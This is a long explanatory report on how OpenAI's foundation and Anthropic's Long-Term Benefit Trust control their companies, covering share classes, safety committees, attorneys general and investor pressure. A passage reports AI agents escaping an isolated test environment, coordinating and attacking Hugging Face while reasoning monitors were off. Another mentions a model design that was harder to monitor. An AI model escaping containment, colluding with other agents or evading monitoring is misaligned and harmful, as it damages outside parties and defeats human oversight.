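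The main comparison is with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

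Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board did the same. The board nearly wiped out the investors. Some of the people said to care most about safety later left to start competing companies, so OpenAI may have ended up less safe. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough shareholder majority can end the trust.

Fried and Reiter's argument is a useful warning about rash directors, but it rests on two failures, and the one at OpenAI is open to other readings. Investors who kept their stakes lost nothing, since the company was worth $80 billion three months later. Fried and Reiter also count Murati among the safety-minded people who eventually left, although she had worked to bring Altman back. A power to remove reckless directors can also be used against directors who are right about a danger that investors would prefer to ignore.

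### Amoral drift

A board may also lose its independence slowly. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call public companies' tendency to abandon social commitments over time "amoral drift". Suppose a company avoids polluting, and a bidder offers its shareholders a higher price because it plans to earn more by polluting. Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm, but feels responsible for the harm only to the extent that their own decision affects the outcome.

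For example, a shareholder might give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were entirely theirs. With a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, they would give up only five cents, so they will sell for almost any gain. The board expects this, so it pollutes first to keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

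Hart and Zingales suggest remedies that all move power away from ordinary shareholders, such as unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted structures of this kind. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in a Harvard Business Review article published less than three weeks after Altman's dismissal.

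*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes Tallarita's point further and argues that these companies guarded against the wrong people. A start-up has little cash and cannot easily borrow, so it pays for scarce resources with equity. At an AI company, those resources are skilled staff and computing power. The people and companies that supply them become what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company by withdrawing. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can usually only vote, sue or sell. On this view, becoming a public benefit corporation would not have saved OpenAI's board, because that status does nothing to limit the power of the staff or Microsoft.

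The argument explains well why taking votes away from investors did not protect the board. It is less convincing as an account of drift in November 2023, because the directors acted on their view of the mission and lost within a week, rather than slowly giving up on it. The chapter's account of what happened is also admittedly speculative.

OpenAI's fundraising a year later is better evidence for the theory, because the company needed capital and its investors asked it to remove the safeguards. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into the company, at a valuation of $157 billion, on the condition that it restructure. Fan and Nguyen report that the deal called for an end to both the nonprofit's control and the cap on returns. If OpenAI did not restructure within two years, investors could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation.

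Investors got only part of what they asked for. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to free the business from the nonprofit. Under profit pressure, the restructuring that October replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, which removed the limit on what investors could earn. The nonprofit, which was supposed to overrule investors, remained in control.

### Companies that foundations control

Foundations control the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and similar companies are common in several other European countries. Their survival suggests that financial pressure doesn't always wear down such arrangements. Fried and Reiter call Ben & Jerry's the only precedent for OpenAI's arrangement, but they mean one in which self-appointed guardians have power over other people's investments. A Danish-style foundation is itself a major owner of the company it controls.

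In 2021, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen published research on how foundations govern the firms they own. According to the summary in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, these firms have been relatively successful financially, and foundation ownership may help them resist short-term pressure for profit and keep to the foundation's purpose. Foundations seem to do this better when their directors keep some distance from the company's managers. But the firms also do well when foundation directors identify strongly with their role and act as "virtual owners" of the business.

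It may be difficult for directors to be separate from a company and also know it well. OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 were well separated from the business, and the chapter suggests this may be why they misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react. The company has since moved the other way. Fried and Reiter found in May 2026 that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Those directors will know the business much better, but they have less of the separation that seems to have helped foundations elsewhere.

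The European record is encouraging about the survival of foundation-owned companies, but it is weaker evidence about safety. A foundation that owns a brewer can usually serve its purpose by keeping the brewer profitable, so its directors seldom have to choose between purpose and profit. An AI developer's directors might have to give up enormous revenue to prevent harm to people outside the company. Financial results can't show whether a foundation's directors would do that.

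The companies also differ in how much they depend on investors and staff. An established business that funds its own growth doesn't have to win over new investors every year. A brewery's workers are unlikely to have most of their wealth in its shares, or an offer from one large partner to hire them all. A closer comparison would be a foundation that dismissed a popular chief executive just before the staff were due to sell their shares.

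## How does OpenAI's foundation control the company?

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, a separate for-profit company, and can veto its safety and security decisions. The company's own board decides most other things. The nonprofit previously had legal authority over the whole business and kept it through the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, but gave up much of it when the current arrangement began on 28 October 2025.

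The nonprofit kept more control than OpenAI proposed in December 2024, when the plan was for it to run charitable projects in health care, education and science and have no more say over the company than any minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit on the public's behalf, pressed for changes and agreed not to oppose the restructuring only after OpenAI had accepted 20 conditions. California's agreement is a memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the nonprofit. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main terms of a matching statement of no objection.

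### Class N shares

When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the company's equity, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also holds a separate class of stock, Class N, and as long as it keeps that stock, the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors. A 26% stake would not normally be enough to give it that power. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board.

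The foundation shares its power to remove directors with the other shareholders. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that fought OpenAI's original plan, noted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Such a vote would be hard to win against the foundation's wishes, because its ordinary shares count in it. Based on October 2025 holdings, investors would need about 90% of everybody else's shares, including Microsoft's. The foundation would name the replacements, but investors could still remove a few directors they consider too attached to the mission.

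The company also needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself, rewrite its stated mission or (except in some acquisitions) create new shares that vote for directors. The foundation's board can give up the Class N stock.

Nearly all the foundation's wealth depends on the company's value. It began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its percentage stake in the company has probably fallen since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the stake would now be 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares.

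The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would make the foundation favour speed over caution in release decisions. That may overstate the warrant's effect. According to OpenAI, the payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so delaying one model would hardly matter. A general policy of holding back might cost the foundation a lot of money, with or without the warrant.

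### Telling a safety decision from a commercial one

Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance its mission against other interests. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI's directors would therefore have no duty to put the mission first unless the charter created one. The attorneys general secured such a duty for safety and security issues, on which the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. On other issues, they must still balance the mission against other interests.

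OpenAI has not published a definition that separates the two kinds of decision. Aguilar and Bracy note that the company's articles of incorporation do not define the phrase. The memorandum gives some guidance. It applies the rule to everything the Safety and Security Committee does in its official role, which it describes as covering both the development and the deployment of models. The details are in a contract between the foundation and the company and in a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which is public. Not For Private Gain could not tell, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

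Many of the hardest decisions involve both safety and money. The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Directors could weigh the savings if the board treated that choice as a matter of engineering and cost, but they would have to ignore what shareholders stood to gain if the board treated it as a safety issue. The same distinction affects decisions about how much computing power to use for testing, or how many people should watch an experiment over a weekend. The memorandum names nobody to decide which rule applies, so in practice the managers who first describe a problem may decide. The committee can bring a decision under the stricter rule by taking it up, but somebody has to tell the committee about it first.

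OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is also broad enough to justify a risky release. OpenAI says that under its structure, the mission and commercial success advance together. A director who thought humanity would be better off if OpenAI stayed ahead of less careful rivals could vote for the release without considering shareholders, and it would be hard to prove in court that shareholders' interests had influenced the vote.

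Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax form. The legally important wording is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum left unchanged, and Delaware's attorney general described that mission as including safe development. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, whose principles include a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain argues that this promise would be legally binding on the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

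### What the committee can see and stop

The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release or require more safeguards even if the model passed the company's own risk thresholds. The foundation's contract with the company is also supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions, which on paper covers models still in training.

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair must sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, but he cannot vote. He receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, and any additional safety information they get. But if managers tell the directors nothing about an incident, this clause gives Kolter no right to hear about it.

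The foundation has a stronger right that could fill the gap. The company must give it reasonable access to research, models and employees free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to get its own investigators and testers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence as of September 2026 that the committee had any dedicated staff, although the foundation had hired people for grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

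The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified at the same trial, in May 2026, that it had formally requested two delays to models. Many other times, its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays. He said there had been no pushback. This weakens a complaint that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had made to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. (The 2023 dismissal was at least an attempt.)

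Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives, but it is the chair's own account, and the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay that managers accept without argument is also weak evidence of what would happen if Altman refused one. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release against management's wishes. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presented the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 as OpenAI's own choice, which leaves the committee's role unclear.

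The Hugging Face incident was a harder test of the committee because it began with models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's reports and press coverage, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

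Staff had made several safety decisions before the attack. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. All of this seems to fall within the committee's remit, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee before the attack became public. It later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

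### Nine directors on both boards

The foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. Those nine owe their loyalty to the foundation's mission and the public when they act for the foundation, but they must also consider the company's shareholders when they act for the company, except on safety and security. Removing a company director takes a majority of the foundation's board, which is six votes, so at least four would have to come from members of the company's board.

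OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, since the more detached directors of 2023 badly misjudged the staff and Microsoft. But Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to hire and fire them means almost nothing and would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the directors' separate duties, delivered by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

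Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Before the latest appointment, Not For Private Gain counted six of ten directors with commercial links to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that buy OpenAI's products. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the restructuring, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A majority of the company's directors must be independent. Employees and managers don't qualify, but the board otherwise decides who does.

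The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second foundation director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano. The foundation announced him as a director, a member of the safety committee and a non-voting observer at the company, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards.

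Christiano is well qualified to question OpenAI's researchers. He led the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and became a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that role, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Like Kolter, he can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

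His appointment reduced the overlap less than OpenAI had led people to expect. The memorandum referred to a "current" foundation director who would serve only on the foundation's board, and OpenAI's website said a second director would "transition" off the company's board. Instead, the foundation added a new director and nobody left the company's board. In October 2025, seven of the foundation's eight directors sat on both boards, and a year later nine of eleven did.

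### The attorneys general as overseers

Hardly anyone except the attorneys general can sue the foundation for neglecting its mission. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of these:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
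- a charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all material facts, and California can hire experts at the foundation's expense to study it. The foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but the length of that notice isn't fixed. Members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter.

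These provisions don't let the attorney general veto a change. If he objected to one, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to block it. The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it alone. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains that the two states' decisions not to object depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions, and that both states kept the right to go to court.

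The attorneys general could also act under charity law. The coalition Not For Private Gain thinks an attorney general could intervene if the foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Those reasons would be hard to prove. The coalition wanted the states to demand that each important committee decision be recorded in writing at the time, but the memorandum does not require this.

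This is unfamiliar work for the states. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* quotes a spokesman for Delaware's attorney general as saying that intervening in a corporate charter "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Delaware hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help it negotiate. Judging whether a model is safe to train would take different experts, and the clause that makes the foundation pay for experts covers only the changes that require 21 days' notice.

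California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has nevertheless acted against OpenAI since the Hugging Face attack. He served the company with a subpoena in late September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued it on 16 November. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A court could decide those claims without ruling on whether the foundation had supervised the company properly.

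### How far OpenAI has kept the conditions

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments against what was publicly known.

| Verdict | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters, Class N control, shared mission, published charter, committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Include the committee's approval right, its chair's access to information, and meetings with the attorneys general |
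| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule, resources for the foundation, majority of independent directors |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protection of teenagers and others, board committees and conflict-of-interest policies |
| Too early to judge | 2 | Second foundation-only director, first annual public report |

Perhaps the most revealing result is that the coalition had no sign of a breach for the eight commitments it presumed were met, but usually no evidence of compliance either. Outsiders cannot check whether the committee's contract is in force or whether Kolter receives the documents he is due.

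Not For Private Gain inferred a possible breach of the mission-only rule from the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but directors who cared only about the mission could still have missed the danger or never heard of it. The finding on resources is better supported, because a committee of part-time directors with no known staff would struggle to follow events like those of June and July. The coalition also found that OpenAI had not updated its safety framework since April 2025, so the document did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

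OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two open items. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is harsher on the company, accepts that it met the minimum requirement.

### A possible share listing

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman has since said the company will not rush. The clearest change to governance during the preparations is the addition of Vélez and Vince to the board, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected with a possible listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain knew of no amendments to the company's charter between the restructuring and September 2026.

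Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its structure before the company goes public. Aguilar and Bracy argue that the foundation's control could cost shareholders money, because a charity bound to its mission can overrule them on safety. The mission-only rule is meant to allow this, but investors who buy shares without understanding the rule may later press for its removal.

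The stock market listing that the company wants would not by itself end the foundation's control. The company would still need the foundation's written approval to weaken the Class N rights, and California would still get 21 days' notice. The foundation's board would decide whether to approve any such change, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would also survive a listing.

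## How does Anthropic's trust share power with founders, staff and investors?

After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had two controlling shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect four of the seven directors, and a company owned by seven co-founders has most of the votes on nearly everything else. The board and staff together can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats, which makes its majority less secure.

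### The 2023 design

Anthropic's early investment documents provided in 2021 for an early version of the trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. The company then reworked the legal structure and looked for suitable people, and it announced the finished version in 2023.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, set up to pursue an aim, in this case the same public purpose as the company's. Its property is the Class T stock. Most private trusts instead hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees mismanage it.

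Anthropic justified the trust as a response to externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on outsiders. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI developer for better terms, but members of the public endangered by a model have no contract with the developer and so cannot charge it for the risk. Public benefit status allowed directors to consider these people's interests but gave directors no incentive to do so. The trust was meant to create that incentive by having trustees with no financial stake in the company choose directors.

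Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. For example, it wanted them to ensure that its leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks even if a rival might reach the market first.

The trust gained its power in stages. The number of directors it could elect rose over time and as the company raised money, and the trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years. Investors who joined in 2023 or later got a board seat of their own. Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design. It called the trust an experiment that it was not ready to recommend to others.

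The trust seems to have filled its fourth board seat in April 2026, a year ahead of the deadline, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan of Novartis. It had already chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a software executive; and, it seems, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Kreps resigned in May, probably over a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Its pseudonymous writer worked from the company's charter and inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell. If so, directors chosen by the trust held four of the seven seats for only a few weeks. The trust had still not replaced Kreps in late October.

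### The five share classes after the listing

The trust holds a single Class T share, which Anthropic created in September 2026 by merging the trust's 1,000 shares into one. The share has no expiry date and carries no vote on general shareholder matters. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They have to rely mostly on choosing directors and giving advice, although the company also needs their approval for certain risk reports.

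The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which issuing more stock cannot dilute, so it decides who fills the three board seats the trust does not control. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so four of them can control the outcome. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if the founders were deadlocked over a candidate whom Class A shareholders supported by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and the public shareholders would in effect decide the election.

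The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote but own only about 10% of the company. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable giving, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but would not change their share of the vote.

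The group includes chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. It does not include Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

Class F disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the listing. The board would then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. Ordinary shareholders would have more votes, but they could not replace all of their directors in a single year.

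Class A shareholders, who include the public, founders and others, together hold the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares the company sells. Anthropic warns them in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

Anthropic's Class N stock carries almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's unrelated Class N stock, which controls that company's board. Amazon and Google are among the holders, and the charitable fund's shares are also Class N. The shares generally convert to Class A if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

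Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned Class E staff shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, including who fills one of the trust's board seats.

### Replacing an ordinary trust director

If the trustees lose confidence in one of their directors, who holds an ordinary Class T seat, they first have to agree among themselves. That would take three of the four trustees now serving, if a simple majority is enough.

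The trust then votes its single Class T share to remove the director, and votes it again to elect a successor. Nobody else owns Class T stock, so the founders' 50.1%, the other shareholders' 49.9% and the staff's Class E shares carry no vote on either decision and cannot block it.

The trustees could do this with three of their four seats, but three reliable votes out of seven would not be enough for the board to dismiss a chief executive or refuse to sell the company.

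### Replacing the designated director

Different rules apply to the fourth trust seat, which is held by a "designated" director. When the trust nominates someone for this seat, or tries to remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the question to the employees. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

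Suppose the trust votes 1 to 0 to give the seat to a critic of the company's safety practices. If the committee approves, the critic joins the board without a staff vote. If the committee refuses, the employees decide. Suppose they cast 6,000 votes and a simple majority wins. The critic would join the board with 3,100 votes, but with 2,900 the trust would have to find someone else.

With the same figures, however, if the trust wants to dismiss the designated director and only 2,900 employees agree, the director stays. The trust could avoid the staff vote by alleging misconduct, but it would need grounds, and the staff could still vote on its choice of successor.

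Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq's rules normally reserve seats on that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because the trust elects most of its board.

### Could founders and staff deny the trust a majority?

The founders and employees could together block the trust's decisions about directors, but neither group can do so alone. The founders have no vote on any Class T seat, and employees get one only if the committee refuses the trust's decision. If the committee sides with the founders and the employees agree, they can protect a sympathetic designated director or reject the trust's candidates one after another.

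The table shows what would follow if the three ordinary trust directors voted together and so did the three directors the founders elect.

| Seats filled | Position of the designated director | Likely vote |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | Sides with the trust's other directors | Trust side wins 4–3 |
| All seven | Sides with the founders' directors | Founders' side wins 4–3 |
| Designated seat vacant | None | 3–3 |
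| One ordinary trust seat vacant | Sides with the trust's other directors | 3–3 |
| One ordinary trust seat vacant | Sides with the founders' directors | Founders' side wins 4–2 |

Tied board votes may favour the founders. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to loops. If the new charter keeps that rule, a single vacancy among the trust's seats would let Dario Amodei decide any question on which the two sides split evenly. He presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal, but the motion would fail on a tie anyway.

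The trust has therefore weakened itself by leaving a seat empty since May, and the trustees have no majority until they fill it. They can do so on their own if it is an ordinary seat, but they need the committee or the staff if it is the designated one.

The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz says, but only in this limited sense. They cannot remove the trust's three ordinary directors or choose their replacements. Boards normally appoint their own committees, so unless the charter fixes the nominating committee's membership, four directors who agreed with the trust could replace the committee's members. The founders and employees would have the best chance of blocking the trust when one of its seats was vacant or its directors disagreed.

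Directors might not vote in blocs. Preferred shareholders gave Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, her seat before the listing, and she has no obvious reason to support the founders on everything. The directors chosen by the trust owe their duties to the company, not to the trustees, and may agree with the Amodeis.

凤凰网 also relays a comparison with OpenAI, where staff loyal to Sam Altman defeated the board in 2023. Anthropic appears to have turned that kind of staff power into a formal right. Its employees can settle a dispute over one director by voting, which is safer than threatening to leave and putting the whole company at risk, as OpenAI's employees had to do. Anthropic's employees can still threaten to leave, and any who also own ordinary shares will have money at stake when they vote.

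### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil "Buddy" Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US

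Only Shah, the chair, is still a trustee. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One of the five seats is vacant.

The trustees elect one another to one-year terms, so they can easily replace a trustee who does little, but one who upsets the others could also lose their seat within a year.

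The 2023 announcement does not mention whether trustees receive a fee or who would set it. Owning no shares protects trustees from one financial temptation, but a large fee that the company controlled would create another.

The Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees could stop either only by persuading the directors or replacing some of them in time, and the three seats they can fill freely would produce only a tied vote.

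### Changing or ending the trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust under its 2023 design. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route a kind of failsafe, meant to protect investors if the trustees behaved badly. The required majority would grow as the company gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

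Anthropic did not say how large a majority was needed to abolish the trust, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors could do it. The 2026 filing makes that look unlikely. According to 凤凰网, once the founders' special control ends, the trust continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it or the trust withdraws with the board's approval.

Holders of just over 15% of the votes could therefore keep the trust in place. The founders' ordinary shares might provide most of those votes, since the founders own about a tenth of the company and a larger part of its voting stock. Giving away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, would reduce their votes, but perhaps by less than expected, because Rijo found that Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities.

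The trustees may well care more about the 85% threshold than investors do. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the legal scholars who worry about reckless guardians, preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because shareholders could end the trust. But a modest minority can block the 85% vote needed to do so, which leaves investors with little protection from trustees who make expensive mistakes.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement

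Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains who can enforce it in court. The voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each sue on their own. Other shareholders can sue only if they together hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power, have held it continuously for a year before suing, and keep it until the case ends.

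The 10% excludes the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. Class N shares don't count either, because the 10% is measured in votes and they carry none. Amazon and Google could hold very large stakes in that class and still not qualify.

At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares were worth about $1.5 trillion, and a tenth of them about $150 billion. The actual threshold is lower because some of the stock is non-voting, but it is probably still tens of billions of dollars. Shareholders who want to sue the directors for failing to balance the company's interests need only $2 million worth of shares. Investors who first bought shares at the listing cannot meet the one-year requirement until November 2027.

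This arrangement holds the company to account better than it does the trustees. The trustees could sue if management withheld information that the agreement promised. But if the trustees neglected their duties in order to please the founders, the founders and the company would have no reason to complain. One trustee could sue the others, or a very large group of investors could act, but investors are unlikely to spend money on making the trust stricter about safety.

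Sharma's list does not include members of the public, even though the trust exists for their benefit. It also includes no public officials, whereas two state attorneys general can hold the OpenAI Foundation to its mission.

### Investors' influence without votes

Anthropic's largest business partners can press the company in ways that do not depend on its share classes. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment and offers loans to pay for some of it. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of stock at the listing. Google bought about $10 billion, and Anthropic could still request another $10 billion from it on certain conditions, according to Zinner.

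Those conditions may matter more to a safety decision than a vote would. Rijo found in the filed exhibits that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If holding back a model caused Anthropic to miss such a target, Anthropic could lose financing as well as sales. The trustees and directors would have to weigh that loss even though Google had not voted.

Anthropic is better placed to resist this pressure than most start-ups. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at around $800 billion, so it cannot go long without revenue or outside funding.

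### Secrecy and slow appointments

Anthropic kept the most important terms of its trust private for three years. In 2023 the company and its lawyers published outlines of the trust agreement, but not the agreement itself. On 22 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the trust had enormous influence under undisclosed rules, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic filed the agreement as part of its listing four days after the Journal's report.

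The filing addresses much of this criticism, but it came late. The trust's designers had defended it as an experiment from which they hoped to learn. Outsiders could not help judge that experiment without knowing how many shareholders could end it or who could sue. Publishing those facts earlier would not obviously have revealed any trade secrets.

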